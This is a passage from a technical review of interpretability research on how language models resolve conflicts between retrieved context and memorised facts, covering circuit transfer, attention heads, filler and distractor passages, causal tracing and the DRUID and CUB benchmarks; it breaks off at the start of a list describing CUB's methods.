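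Both lists usually come from averages over a dataset, which can hide heads that matter only for some prompts. A head that adds 2.0 to the right logit on one prompt in twenty and nothing on the others averages 0.1, so it ranks below a head that adds 0.2 every time. Yet the first head may determine the answer whenever it is active. Opposite contributions can also cancel out, as Campregher and colleagues found with heads whose effects changed direction between categories of answer. Ranking the heads separately for each prompt and counting how often each one ranks near the top would reveal both kinds.

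### Different circuits for one task

Studies of circuits in general provide better evidence on these questions than most studies of knowledge conflicts do, because some circuit studies repeat their search for a circuit and test each one they find on other prompts. A circuit here is a set of connections, each carrying the output of one head or feed-forward block to a later one.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a pure copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should then produce the target word. Four sets of prompts each used words from a different frequency band, from rarer to very common, and a fifth set mixed the bands. The team searched for a circuit three times per set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Their method removes a connection if replacing its signal with one from a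 corrupted prompt barely changes the output.

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for different frequency bands had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.366. Circuits from fresh samples of the same band overlapped by only 0.385, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

To find out whether the differences mattered, the team took the connections common to all five sets and added those found for only one. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the set that the extra connections came from and by 0.733 on the other sets. They call the ratio transfer efficiency:

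$$TE = \frac{\text{average gain on the other sets}}{\text{gain on the original set}}$$

It was 97% in this model and between 81% and 97% across all five. The extra connections therefore helped with copying regardless of how common the words were.

Whole circuits transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than the other way around. In Pythia-1.4b, they gave the right answer 92.1% of the time in the first direction and 71.7% in the second. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained more of the connections that the others used. A comparison of short and long prompts should likewise test transfer in both directions.

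The heads central to the task were more stable than the connections. All 25 heads in Pythia-1.4b that attended from the last position to the answer appeared in all five sets. A list of heads may therefore stay much the same even when a search replaces one of their connections with another.

The team also varied length slightly by removing the ten words in the middle. In Pythia-160m, circuits for the two versions had an overlap of 0.539, and the circuits were 96.7% as accurate on the other version as on their own. But ten random words are very different from several retrieved passages, and nothing in this task conflicts with the model's memory.

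### Copying and memory as separate routes

High transfer would mean little if the test could never show low transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt indicated which rule to use. One rule was to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training.

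Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads in the last three of the four layers impaired copying but not recall of the memorised table, while disabling the feed-forward blocks in those layers impaired recall but not copying. The full comparison covered these six models. The results table shows their results beside those from the copying task.

| Circuits compared | Jaccard overlap | Transfer | Measure of transfer |
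|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4b, same frequency band, new sample | 0.385 | 1.017 | Ratio of accuracies |
| Pythia-1.4b, different frequency bands | 0.366 | 0.970 | Transfer efficiency |
| Small models, same rule, new sample | 0.789 | 0.999 | Ratio of accuracies |
| Small models, different rules | 0.211 | −0.056 | Transfer efficiency |

The connections specific to one rule slightly lowered accuracy on the other, so the test can detect separate routes when they exist.

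The raw overlaps of 0.366 and 0.211 look fairly similar, although transfer was almost complete in one case and absent in the other. Much of the reason is that the two sets of circuits differ in how much they would overlap by chance. The Pythia-1.4b circuits contain about 2.8% of the model's connections, so two random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.014. The small models' circuits for the two rules cover a much larger share of a much smaller network, so random circuits of their size would overlap by 0.141. Relative to chance, the Pythia circuits were closely related and the circuits for the two rules were not.

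The two-rule task is the closest of these experiments to a knowledge conflict, since one answer is in the prompt and the other is in the weights. But the team kept only the models whose two routes to an answer were separate, and the first token always indicated which rule applied. A pretrained model given a false passage gets no such signal. Its heads may also serve both routes, as most of the influential heads did in Pham and colleagues' study of rival memories.

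### A circuit that failed on another prompt

Changing a sentence's structure may affect which circuit a model uses more than changing its vocabulary. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separately identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts that called for a singular or plural verb. The circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They argue that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

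The copying task shows that low overlap alone does not establish that, but they also tested transfer between two prompts. One was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the other was "The teachers the parent". The two circuits had 712 and 754 connections and shared 164, a Jaccard overlap of 0.126, which is about ten times the overlap expected by chance in this model.

The score was the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones. On the "teachers" prompt, the full model scored 0.120 and the prompt's own circuit 0.072, but the "senators" circuit scored −0.224. The "teachers" circuit transferred fairly well to the "senators" prompt, scoring 0.257 compared with the full model's 0.353.

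Wu, Tonin and Cevher say the circuit pushed the model the opposite way from what they intended, which may overstate the failure. In their test, every connection outside the circuit carries a signal from a corrupted prompt that calls for the other verb form. A circuit that did nothing would therefore probably leave the model favouring the wrong verb, and the paper doesn't report how strongly. The "senators" circuit clearly failed to transfer to the second prompt, but it may have had no effect there rather than a harmful one.

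### Predicting errors from an inactive circuit

Shared components may still help to predict when a model will fail. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They compared the 1% of feed-forward units that contributed most in each language with the top 1% for digits.

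| Format | Median accuracy (%) | Overlap with the units for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4 | – |
| English | 36.4 | 0.145 |
| Spanish | 17.9 | 0.078 |
| Italian | 6.8 | 0.069 |

Unrelated lists would overlap by about 0.005, so all three figures are well above chance. But an overlap of 0.145 means the English and digit lists shared only about a quarter of their units.

The team then measured how much the digit units contributed to each answer. The model was almost always wrong when these units contributed little. It was right more often when they contributed a lot, but the outcome was still hard to predict. A simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicted correctness about as well as the units' contribution did in English, and better in Spanish and Italian.

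By analogy, a model would rarely follow a retrieved passage if its known context heads contribute little, but it might not follow the passage even if those heads are strongly active. The arithmetic study is only indirect evidence for this because it measured feed-forward units instead of heads. De Varda and colleagues also point out that they can tell whether two formats engage the same units, but not what those units compute.

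### From templates to natural sentences

Some circuits transfer from artificial prompts to ordinary text. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used template sentences such as "The key to the cabinet" to find a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head for verb agreement in Pythia-1b. Replacing their outputs with average values removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing them with outputs from a matching sentence, with the subject switched between singular and plural, produced 83% of the change that switching the subject itself produced.

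On 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia, these figures were 73% and 82%. This is good evidence for the same effect on both kinds of text, although the natural examples had no competing answers and the team had to write a matching version of each by hand. A small change in form can still make the circuit fail, as it did on templates with an adverb added at the end.

This model's training also shows that the same behaviour can come to depend on different heads. Early in training, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about the subject's number to the verb. A head in layer 13 later became the main route. The model chose the right verbs in 99.0% of sentence pairs at the early stage and 94.8% at the end.

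### Controls for a fair comparison

Comparing heads on short and long prompts requires random heads matched by layer. Searches on knowledge conflicts tend to select middle and late layers, where removing any head might affect the answer more than removing one at random from the whole model. Each random set should therefore have as many heads in every layer as the list under test. The expected overlap needs the same correction:

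$$E = \sum_{\ell} \frac{a_\ell\, b_\ell}{n_\ell}$$

Here $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the number of heads each list has in layer $\ell$, and $n_\ell$ is the layer's total. If both lists of 51 heads were spread evenly over the same 16 of 32 layers, they would share 5.1 heads by chance on average, instead of 2.5.

Researchers also need to repeat each search on new samples, because its stability varies widely. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a model should expect a word like "engineer", and after "The bridge was flooded by the", a word like "storm". Their circuits from three different samples overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0, far more than those in Pythia-1.4b. (Their random comparison sets matched the circuits in size but not by layer.)

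A third control is to locate heads afresh on the target data. Suppose that pruning heads found on short prompts changes 10% of answers on long prompts, while pruning layer-matched random heads changes 4%. If heads found on long prompts change 12%, the short-prompt heads achieve three quarters of the available effect:

$$\frac{10 - 4}{12 - 4} = 0.75$$

If heads found on long prompts change 40%, the heads found on short prompts have only a sixth of that effect. The second search is needed to tell these cases apart. The final test must use prompts that neither search used, or the heads found on long prompts will have an unfair advantage.

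Punzo and colleagues ran a similar check using names instead of ordinary nouns as the expected answers. The original circuits were right 69% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, while circuits found on the new task were right 92% to 96% of the time. The old and new circuits overlapped by about 0.4 to 0.7.

The answer words should also stay the same. The table shows the original circuits' percentage accuracy when the researchers changed the prompts, the answers or both. The last column shows the whole model's accuracy when both changed.

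| Model | New prompts | New answers | Both new | Whole model, both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95 | 69 | 5 | 86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70 | 83 | 47 | 84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91 | 89 | 17 | 94 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33 | 79 | 52 | 94 |

In three of the four models, changing both did much more damage than changing either alone. Moving from prompts with false capitals to real search queries changes both, so a failure on those queries would not show that longer text was the cause.

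Even the format of an answer can block transfer. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, gave Llama 3.2 3B worked examples of one task and replaced its internal states at those examples with states from another task. For one pair of tasks, this made the model write a word in capitals, instead of repeating it, 96% of the time. But transfer fell to zero between two versions of the capitals task that differed only in a final full stop, and between giving a word's length as "5" and as "five". Changing the labels "positive" and "negative" to "good" and "bad" had little effect on transfer. The experiment changed the residual stream at many positions, so it does not show which heads were responsible.

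For the question about the president's residence, a fair short prompt would contain the single statement "The president of France lives in the Luxembourg Palace", followed by the same question as the five-passage prompt. Scoring would begin at "Luxembourg" or "Élysée". Each name should have the same spelling and spacing in both prompts, because a model may tokenize a word differently after a space than after a quotation mark.

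## How length, irrelevant text and several documents change the conflict

Researchers have separately tested the effects of most of the differences between the one-sentence France prompt and the five passages about the president's residence. They mainly measured which answer a model gives. Only a few studies looked inside the model, and those measured attention or whole layers rather than the effect of removing a single head.

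### Filler between the false statement and the question

Fouilhé and colleagues ran the widest test of filler, inserting text between a false statement about a capital and the question about it. One filler was a paragraph on plant-cell biology that names no country or capital. Others listed the capitals of other countries or used Wikipedia text describing a country, with the relevant capital removed. They tested fillers of 32 to 1,024 tokens on the Pythia models, with 2,000 prompts for each combination.

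In Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens of plant biology raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. The other Pythia models with at least 1.4 billion parameters moved the same way, while the models with 160 and 410 million parameters followed the statement less as the filler grew. Lists of other capitals lowered the share at almost every size. (The main text reports the same for Wikipedia text about the country in question, but an appendix says that this text had no apparent influence.)

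The rise is the opposite of what diluted attention would produce. It also complicates the comparison between single sentences and supportive paragraphs, because in two Pythia models, adding more than 512 tokens of biology text made the false answer more likely than adding a coherent paragraph written to support it did.

Pythia was unusual. The next table shows how 128 tokens of biology text changed the share of context answers in some of the 31 models.

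| Model | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | +63.8 |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning 8B | +22.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +18.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, before post-training | +16.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, after post-training | −28.2 |
| Ministral-3 Base 3B | −38.8 |

In this test the team compared only the probabilities of the two capitals, so every answer that the false capital lost went to the real one. The two Qwen3-4B rows are the most informative for research on heads because post-training reversed the effect of the filler. Retrieval heads largely survive post-training in the models that Wu and colleagues examined. If that holds for Qwen3 too, two models with largely the same retrieval heads can respond to filler in opposite ways. Supportive paragraphs helped the false answer in every model.

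The position of the false statement also mattered, at least in Pythia. Pythia-2.8B followed the statement 41% of the time when the biology paragraph came before both the statement and the question, and 93% when the paragraph came between them. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that a simple account based on induction heads predicts the reverse, because copying should be easier when the statement is recent. With 512 tokens of other countries' capitals, Pythia-1.4B followed the false statement 29.6% of the time when it came first and 7.8% when it was in the middle of the list. The travel site's false sentence about the Luxembourg Palace is also in the middle of the prompt, but the surrounding text is less similar to it.

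These results all measure behaviour, but the team's logit-lens runs also give some evidence about what happens inside the network. As described earlier, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network, whether or not the prompt contained 128 tokens of biology text. This suggests filler does not move the conflict to a very different depth. It does not show whether the same heads are involved, since the second half of GPT-2 XL alone contains 600 of them. Filler could weaken one set of late heads or bring in another set, and the logit-lens results would look much the same in both cases.

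### The wording of the question

To test the effect of wording, Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement fixed and tried five prompt endings, without filler, on all 31 models. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital after a plain question ("What is the capital of Poland?"), but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended in "Of course, the capital of Poland is". (The abstract mentions swings of up to 80 points, but the main text reports this larger one.) The swings were only 7 to 16 points in GPT-2, while in Pythia they grew from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest.

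For comparison, Yu and colleagues raised the share of context answers by 60 points by reversing head 15.7 in Pythia-1.4b. Changing the wording can therefore have a larger effect than the most striking intervention on a head. A head found with one wording may also have been tested only where the model already strongly favors either the context or its memorized answer.

The effect of length also depends on the prompt's wording. With "Poland's capital is", the Pythia models rarely gave the answer from the context without filler, but often did with 128 tokens of biology text. With "Of course", the larger models gave the context answer at most 20% of the time, even with the filler. An experiment that tests length with only one wording could therefore find a large effect or almost none.

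Negating the statement shows how much of this behaviour is mere copying. Pythia-12B chose London 42 points less often when the prompt said that the capital is *not* London than when it said that it is. Pythia-160M chose London at nearly the same rate in both cases. Filler text weakened the effect of "not", so in longer texts, models may use a name more readily than the claim made about it. This evidence is also behavioural, and the team did not test whether copying heads were responsible.

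### Neutral text and competing text

In most long prompts, added length brings added content that resembles what the model is looking for. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated the two with invented facts such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". Each prompt hid one such sentence at a random depth and ended by asking for the code. The surrounding text was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or consisted of statements in the same format about nouns drawn from a list of 51. Liu measured the loss that the surrounding text caused as

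$$\Delta = \log \frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p_{\text{long}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct code and the short prompt contains no surrounding text.

With 32,000 tokens of random numbers, the median loss in Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.004, a 0.4% fall in probability. With competing statements, it was 4.76, which leaves less than a hundredth of the original probability. Three other small models also had small losses with up to about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, but a fifth model, OLMo-2-1B, lost 0.57 at 2,048 tokens.

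Statements that gave the river a rival code accounted for most of the loss. In 2,048-token prompts, the average loss in Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.03 with no rival code, 1.37 with one and 3.45 with six or more. Up to five statements about other nouns made almost no difference.

However, the long prompts exaggerate the failure. Nothing in them marks 4821 as the right code, and at 32,768 tokens they contained about 50 rival codes on average, so even a perfect reader could only guess. The model's accuracy of 11% to 21% at 8,000 tokens and above is better than a random choice among the codes. The experiment therefore tests how the model chooses among contradictory sentences more than whether it loses evidence in a long text. It also does not involve parametric memory, because no model could have learned the codes in training.

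Liu's attention measurements are direct evidence on whether heads found in short prompts stay relevant in long ones. For each model configuration, Liu picked the eight heads that attended most to the hidden sentence when it stood alone, then measured the same eight in the longer prompts. Their average attention to the sentence, $a^*$, was 0.51 to 0.77 in the short prompts and 0.17 to 0.31 among competing statements. Across 126,473 trials on the five models, $\log(1/a^*)$ explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, while the logarithm of the length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until $a^*$ fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

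So heads chosen on a short prompt can still carry information about the answer in a much longer one. The relation held from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens in both models for which Liu analysed it at those lengths, with attention explaining about a third of the variation. But in prompts without a rival code, attention explained at most 10%. Liu did not alter any head, so the loss of attention may reflect the model's choice rather than cause it. Liu also did not repeat the search for heads in the long prompts, so it is unclear whether other heads had become more important.

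Du and colleagues found earlier evidence that length alone harms performance by hiding the added text from the model's attention but leaving its positions in place. Liu repeated this in the code task and found that hidden filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler had no effect when it was visible to the model. This is probably because hiding the filler leaves a long gap in positions, which does not occur in training. Some visible filler does lower accuracy on other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 4,096 tokens that included blank padding lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 59.1% to 36.0%.

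### Real passages that look relevant

Retrieved passages compete more subtly, by discussing the right subject without answering the question. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) tested this with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt contained one passage with the answer. The rest was a mix of harmless text and "hard" passages from Wikipedia, which a keyword search ranked as relevant but which lacked the answer.

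Replacing the first 10% of the harmless text with hard passages did a disproportionate share of the damage. For Qwen2.5-7B on one version of Natural Questions, it caused 58% of the total loss of accuracy. Gao and colleagues explain the pattern by the way attention weights share a fixed total. If hard passages make up a fraction $p$ of the distracting text, and each attracts $r$ times as much attention as harmless text of the same length, the attention left for the right passage is approximately proportional to

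$$\frac{1}{1 + p\,(r-1)}$$

With $r = 30$, attention to the right passage falls to about a quarter of its original level when 10% of the text is hard, and to a thirtieth when all of it is. Most of the fall therefore comes from the first 10%. The team reports that attention measurements on retrieval heads fit this explanation. As in Liu's work, the evidence about components covers only where they attend.

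The first 10% is also a smaller drop than the title suggests. At 128,000 tokens it is roughly 100 passages, far more than the five in the France example. The team did not compare wrong answers with the models' memorized answers, so the results do not show whether the models answered from memory when attention to the right passage fell.

In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary RAG, using about 1,500 tokens. They gave two small models 20 excerpts of 50 words each, one of which contained the answer. They then replaced 15 of the 19 strongest competitors with excerpts that a search ranked much lower, keeping the length nearly the same.

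| Exact answers (%) | Right excerpt alone | With 19 strong competitors | With 4 strong and 15 weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 |

The replacement recovered only about a fifth of Phi-2's loss and less of Qwen's. Qwen's gain in exact answers could be due to chance, and it disappeared when Repantis and colleagues used 80-word excerpts. Length or the number of excerpts may account for the rest of the loss. So may the four strong competitors that remained, if Gao and colleagues are right that the first few cause most of the harm. Repantis and colleagues measured only behaviour.

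Luo, Cao and Luo (2025), in *AttnComp*, paired questions with documents from progressively lower in the search results. As relevance fell, heads attended more to the first token of the context, as expected of an attention sink, though some irrelevant documents still received a lot of attention. The team did not test conflicts with memory, but a head that has shifted its attention to the first token carries less information from the passages, which could leave memory with more influence over the answer.

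### Memory in long prompts

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, looked for such an effect in the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used names shared by several people. For example, both models answer from memory that Wang Nan is a table tennis player, but one passage describes a speed skater with the same name. For each model, they collected 300 cases in which its answer from memory stayed the same across repeated questions. They then added irrelevant text around either a passage that contradicted this answer or one that agreed with it.

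As the prompts grew longer, the models increasingly gave the remembered answer even though the passage contradicted it. Both models did better when the passage agreed with memory, by up to ten percentage points in Llama.

The advantage could also grow because a model fails to find the passage more often in a long text and falls back on the remembered answer, which counts as correct only when the passage agrees with it. Fu and colleagues argue that models come to rely more on memory, but their behavioural results fit both explanations. Their passages are also true statements about different people who share a name, so a model that answers "table tennis player" may have picked the better-known Wang Nan.

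The same team tested STRING, a method that helps models use distant text by replacing large distances between words with smaller ones that were common in training. STRING improved answers when the passage contained the solution, but worsened them when the passage was useless and the model already knew the answer. Better access to the context can therefore weaken the use of memory. However, STRING changes how position works throughout the model, so this result does not identify particular heads.

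Some questions require both the model's memory and the text. In the team's hybrid needle-in-a-haystack test, a prompt might ask for the favourite thing of the person who wrote a certain book. The model has to remember who the author is, then find the sentence in a long text that gives the author's favourite thing. To stop models from copying the only sentence of this kind, the researchers added up to three similar sentences about other people. The table gives the share of the expected answer's words that appeared in the reply, averaged over many text lengths.

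| Model | Ordinary needle test, three extra facts | Hybrid test, no extra facts | Hybrid test, three extra facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8 | 96.7 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 95.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9 | 90.7 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | – | 94.2 | 98.9 |

The hybrid columns allow replies of up to 64 tokens, whereas the ordinary test allowed 32. Without extra facts, most models did well, probably because they could skip the step that needs memory. When they had to know whose favourite thing to look for, only the largest Qwen model stayed near its best. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model did hardly better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

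This test contains no knowledge conflict, because memory and the text each supply a different part of the answer, and Fu and colleagues did not examine any heads. It still suggests a risk in pruning memory heads to make a model follow its documents. If those heads do recall facts, removing them could damage answers to questions like these, and neither a test with a one-sentence conflict nor an ordinary needle test would reveal the damage.

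### When a passage repeats what the model remembers

The fifth passage in the France example states the memorised answer, "the Élysée". Jin and colleagues tested a small version of this situation by putting a true sentence before the false one: "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of France is Rome." GPT-2 XL then gave the memorised capital 97.6% of the time, compared with about 59% for the false sentence alone. The false sentence was closer to the question, so the model was not just repeating the most recent capital.

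To find out where "Paris" came from, the researchers again blocked the last token's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. With the false sentence alone, the model had drawn the answer partly from "France", which is a sign of recall. With both sentences, it mostly stopped using "France" and copied "Paris" from the true sentence. Jin and colleagues looked only at prompts on which the model gave the memorised answer, but it did so on nearly all of them.

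This evidence about components poses a problem for the usual labels. On the shorter prompt, a head that copies a capital from the text supports "Rome", so it counts as a context head. With one true sentence added, the same copying can support "Paris", and a head that recalls the capital from "France" may have little left to add. Each head's effect on the answer can therefore change even if the head keeps doing the same thing. The experiment blocked every head in a group of layers together, so it does not identify which heads copied "Paris" or show whether the same heads had copied "Rome".

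With the five passages about the president's residence, pruning heads that copy from the context might likewise remove support for "Élysée" along with "Luxembourg". How far the two-sentence result applies here is uncertain, because GPT-2 XL was given a true sentence that matched the question's wording exactly, while the news report mentions the residence only in passing.

### Number, order and agreement of documents

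When sources disagree, the balance between them matters more than the presence of one contradicting passage. Naphade tested four models on yes-or-no questions with about nine web paragraphs each, divided almost evenly between the two sides. These mixed sets changed only 10% to 22% of the models' initial answers, while different documents that all opposed the initial answer changed 63% to 68%. It also took more additional evidence to change the models' answers when the prompt already contained one paragraph on each side.

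Order had a smaller effect. Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the paragraph supporting that answer came first than when it came last. Pythia behaved differently with lists of capitals, where the middle was the worst place for a statement, but the two experiments have little in common beyond changing the order.

When asked, the models detected the disagreements in about 90% of cases, but they were much worse at identifying what had influenced their answers. Naphade removed each paragraph in turn to find the one whose absence changed the answer's probability most, and Llama 3.1 70B identified that paragraph for only 26% of questions. Asking a model which passage it relied on is therefore a poor substitute for an intervention. All of these results concern behaviour, and "yes" or "no" answers provide little evidence about heads that copy names.

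More recent commercial models readily follow a single false sentence. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed a contradicting sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first answered unaided and then saw the same sentence presented as a new source that disagreed, they followed it in 85.1% and 84.0% of cases, respectively. Resistance was stronger for well-known facts. Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence for 85% of the least popular third of the facts, but for only 54% of the most popular third.

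Jeripity Venkata attributes the resistance to the model's memory, which becomes active when it first answers and competes with the conflicting text. The two-sentence experiment suggests that the model may instead be copying its first answer, which is now part of the prompt, without recalling it again. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by inserting a first answer that the model did not give and that its memory does not support. If the model resisted changing that answer just as strongly, copying or a preference for consistency would be the better explanation.

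Instructions had an even larger effect. All five models followed the document nearly every time when told to rely only on it. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed the document between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

Models can also rely less on memory when they read more documents. Jeripity Venkata cites work by Chen and colleagues in which fewer than 3.6% of answers came from memory when models read 50 to 100 passages. Fu and colleagues found the opposite trend as they lengthened their prompts. The two results are compatible if the passages added in Chen's work supported an answer and the text added in Fu's was irrelevant. In that case, knowing that a context is long is not enough to predict whether a model will answer from memory or from the text.

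### Tracing an answer through a retrieved passage

Three studies looked inside models to see whether a passage displaces memory, using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher corrupts some words of the prompt with noise, then puts back one activation from the normal run to see how far it restores the answer. The effect of that activation on answer $y$ is

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(y) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(y)$$

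Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, applied this to Llama 2 7B and Phi-2. They asked about facts with and without a short context, written by GPT-4, that contained the answer exactly once. In Llama, restoring feed-forward outputs at the last word of the subject had an average effect of 0.2 without the context and 0.0375 with it, about a fifth as large. Earlier work had located the recall of facts in the feed-forward blocks at the subject, so the team concluded that models use the context as a shortcut and rely very little on memory.

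They supported this by cutting attention from the last token to the subject in the question, which lowered the answer's probability by less than 5% when the prompt included a context. In *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) report that the same cut without a context lowered it by 20% in Llama and 25% in Phi-2. This paper comes from largely the same team and uses the same models and facts, so it is not independent confirmation. It reports larger reductions in the subject's role than the first, about tenfold in Llama and 35-fold in Phi-2. A caption in the first paper also gives the 20% and 25% figures for a different condition, cutting attention to the answer in the context.

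The comparison is uneven because Wadhwa and colleagues corrupted only the subject in prompts without a context, but corrupted both the subject and the entire context in prompts with one. Restoring a single part therefore had to offset more corruption when there was a context, which may explain some of the fivefold reduction. The tracing result for Llama also comes from just 50 prompts, because each run was slow.

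More importantly, the context stated the answer that the experimenters expected the model to know, so there was no conflict, and the model could rely less on its memory without losing accuracy. The finding that a model copies "Paris" from a passage does not show that it would copy "Rome" if it remembered "Paris". Both papers also leave long and noisy contexts for later work.

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, did test conflicts. They studied ATLAS, a model that its developers trained together with a search system, and kept only facts that it answered correctly both with and without a context. They then replaced the answer in the context with a false one and measured

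$$Y = \log \frac{P(\text{false answer} \mid \text{context})}{P(\text{true answer} \mid \text{context})}$$

ATLAS generally followed the context. When it did, restoring activations at the false answer had by far the largest effect. Farahani and Johansson also corrupted either the subject or the words that state the relation, such as "capital", to see what made the model treat a context as relevant. The subject and relation words both mattered in the early layers, and the answer word became important in later layers. They interpret this as a check for relevance followed by copying.

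Their examples show how crude the check can be. When asked for the capital of Sweden and given only a sentence stating that Milan became well known in Sweden, ATLAS answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.98. It answered "Stockholm" when the sentence no longer mentioned Sweden. By this standard, a visitor's guide that names both France and a palace could prompt copying even if it doesn't mention where the president lives.

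Most of these contexts were single sentences built from templates. An appendix repeats the tests on real documents from ATLAS's own search system and finds similar patterns, which makes this the best evidence of the three for retrieved text. But these tests used only documents that mentioned the subject and the answer once each, and the model saw one document per question. ATLAS also reads its input with one network and writes the answer with another, unlike the Llama and GPT models in which researchers have located memory heads and context heads. The tracing restored whole attention or feed-forward blocks over several layers, so it cannot show whether memory heads or context heads took part in the relevance check or the copying.

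## Whether head interventions work on real retrieved passages

Two linked studies offer the best evidence on whether heads located on one-sentence prompts are useful with retrieved text. The DRUID study measured how retrieved evidence differs from synthetic conflicts, and the CUB benchmark applied PH3, the pruning method of Jin and colleagues, to both kinds of text.

### How natural evidence differs from synthetic conflicts

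Hagström and colleagues compared DRUID with CounterFact and with ConflictQA, a dataset in which language models wrote the claims and much of the evidence. They formatted each example in all three datasets as a claim followed by a piece of evidence.

| Average or share | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of evidence (characters) | 45 | 570 | 745 |
| Claim's words that recur in the evidence | 93% | 76% | 66% |
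| Evidence repeats the claim word for word | 50% | 6% | 5% |
| Evidence contains hedging words | under 0.1% | 15% | 37% |
| Evidence refers to an outside source | 0% | 27% | 41% |
| Perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B | 173 | 8 | 16 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and Llama predicted CounterFact's sentences far worse than ordinary web pages. DRUID's documents also disagree about 451 of its 1,329 claims, with at least one piece of evidence supporting the claim and another refuting it.

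To score how much a model used the evidence, the team asked Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B to answer "True", "False" or "None" to each claim, first without the evidence and then with it. For each possible answer $t$, they divided the change in probability by the largest change possible in that direction:

$$\Delta(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P_{\text{with}}(t) - P_{\text{without}}(t)}{1 - P_{\text{without}}(t)} & \text{if } t \text{ became more likely} \\[2ex] \dfrac{P_{\text{with}}(t) - P_{\text{without}}(t)}{P_{\text{without}}(t)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

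The score, called ACU, is the average of the three values after reversing the sign for the two answers the evidence does not support. Suppose the evidence refutes a claim, and "False" rises from 0.4 to 0.7, while "True" falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and "None" falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Each answer has moved half as far as it could in the right direction, so the score is 0.5. A negative score means the model moved away from its evidence, which the team calls context-repulsion.

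On the synthetic data, the models responded much more to supporting evidence than to refuting evidence, and often showed context-repulsion when evidence refuted the claim. On DRUID, supporting evidence had less effect and repulsion was rare. Hagström and colleagues suggest that how the synthetic data was made exaggerated both effects. Llama 2 7B wrote ConflictQA's claims and ChatGPT wrote some of the supporting texts, and earlier work had found that models readily follow text that agrees with their memory. In CounterFact, the refuting sentence states the true fact, which a model should follow easily, but the strange sentences may have confused the models.

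The overall averages depend heavily on the prompt. With three worked examples in a prompt tuned on DRUID, Llama scored 0.84 on DRUID and 0.74 on CounterFact. With no examples, it scored 0.34 on DRUID and 0.57 on CounterFact. Synthetic data such as CounterFact therefore doesn't always make a model look better at using its context.

No single property of DRUID's evidence, such as its length or its similarity to the claim, predicted well whether a model would use it. The source was more informative, since both models followed refuting evidence more readily when it came from a fact-checking site. Making a synthetic prompt longer or adding hedges would therefore probably not make it a good substitute for retrieved text. Dated news questions still require invented falsehoods. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) had a model write 96.8% of their false passages, and they tested instructions rather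 than attention heads.

### The CUB benchmark

Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CUB*, compared seven ways of changing how a model uses its context:

- PH3 set to favour the context.
- PH3 set to favour memory.
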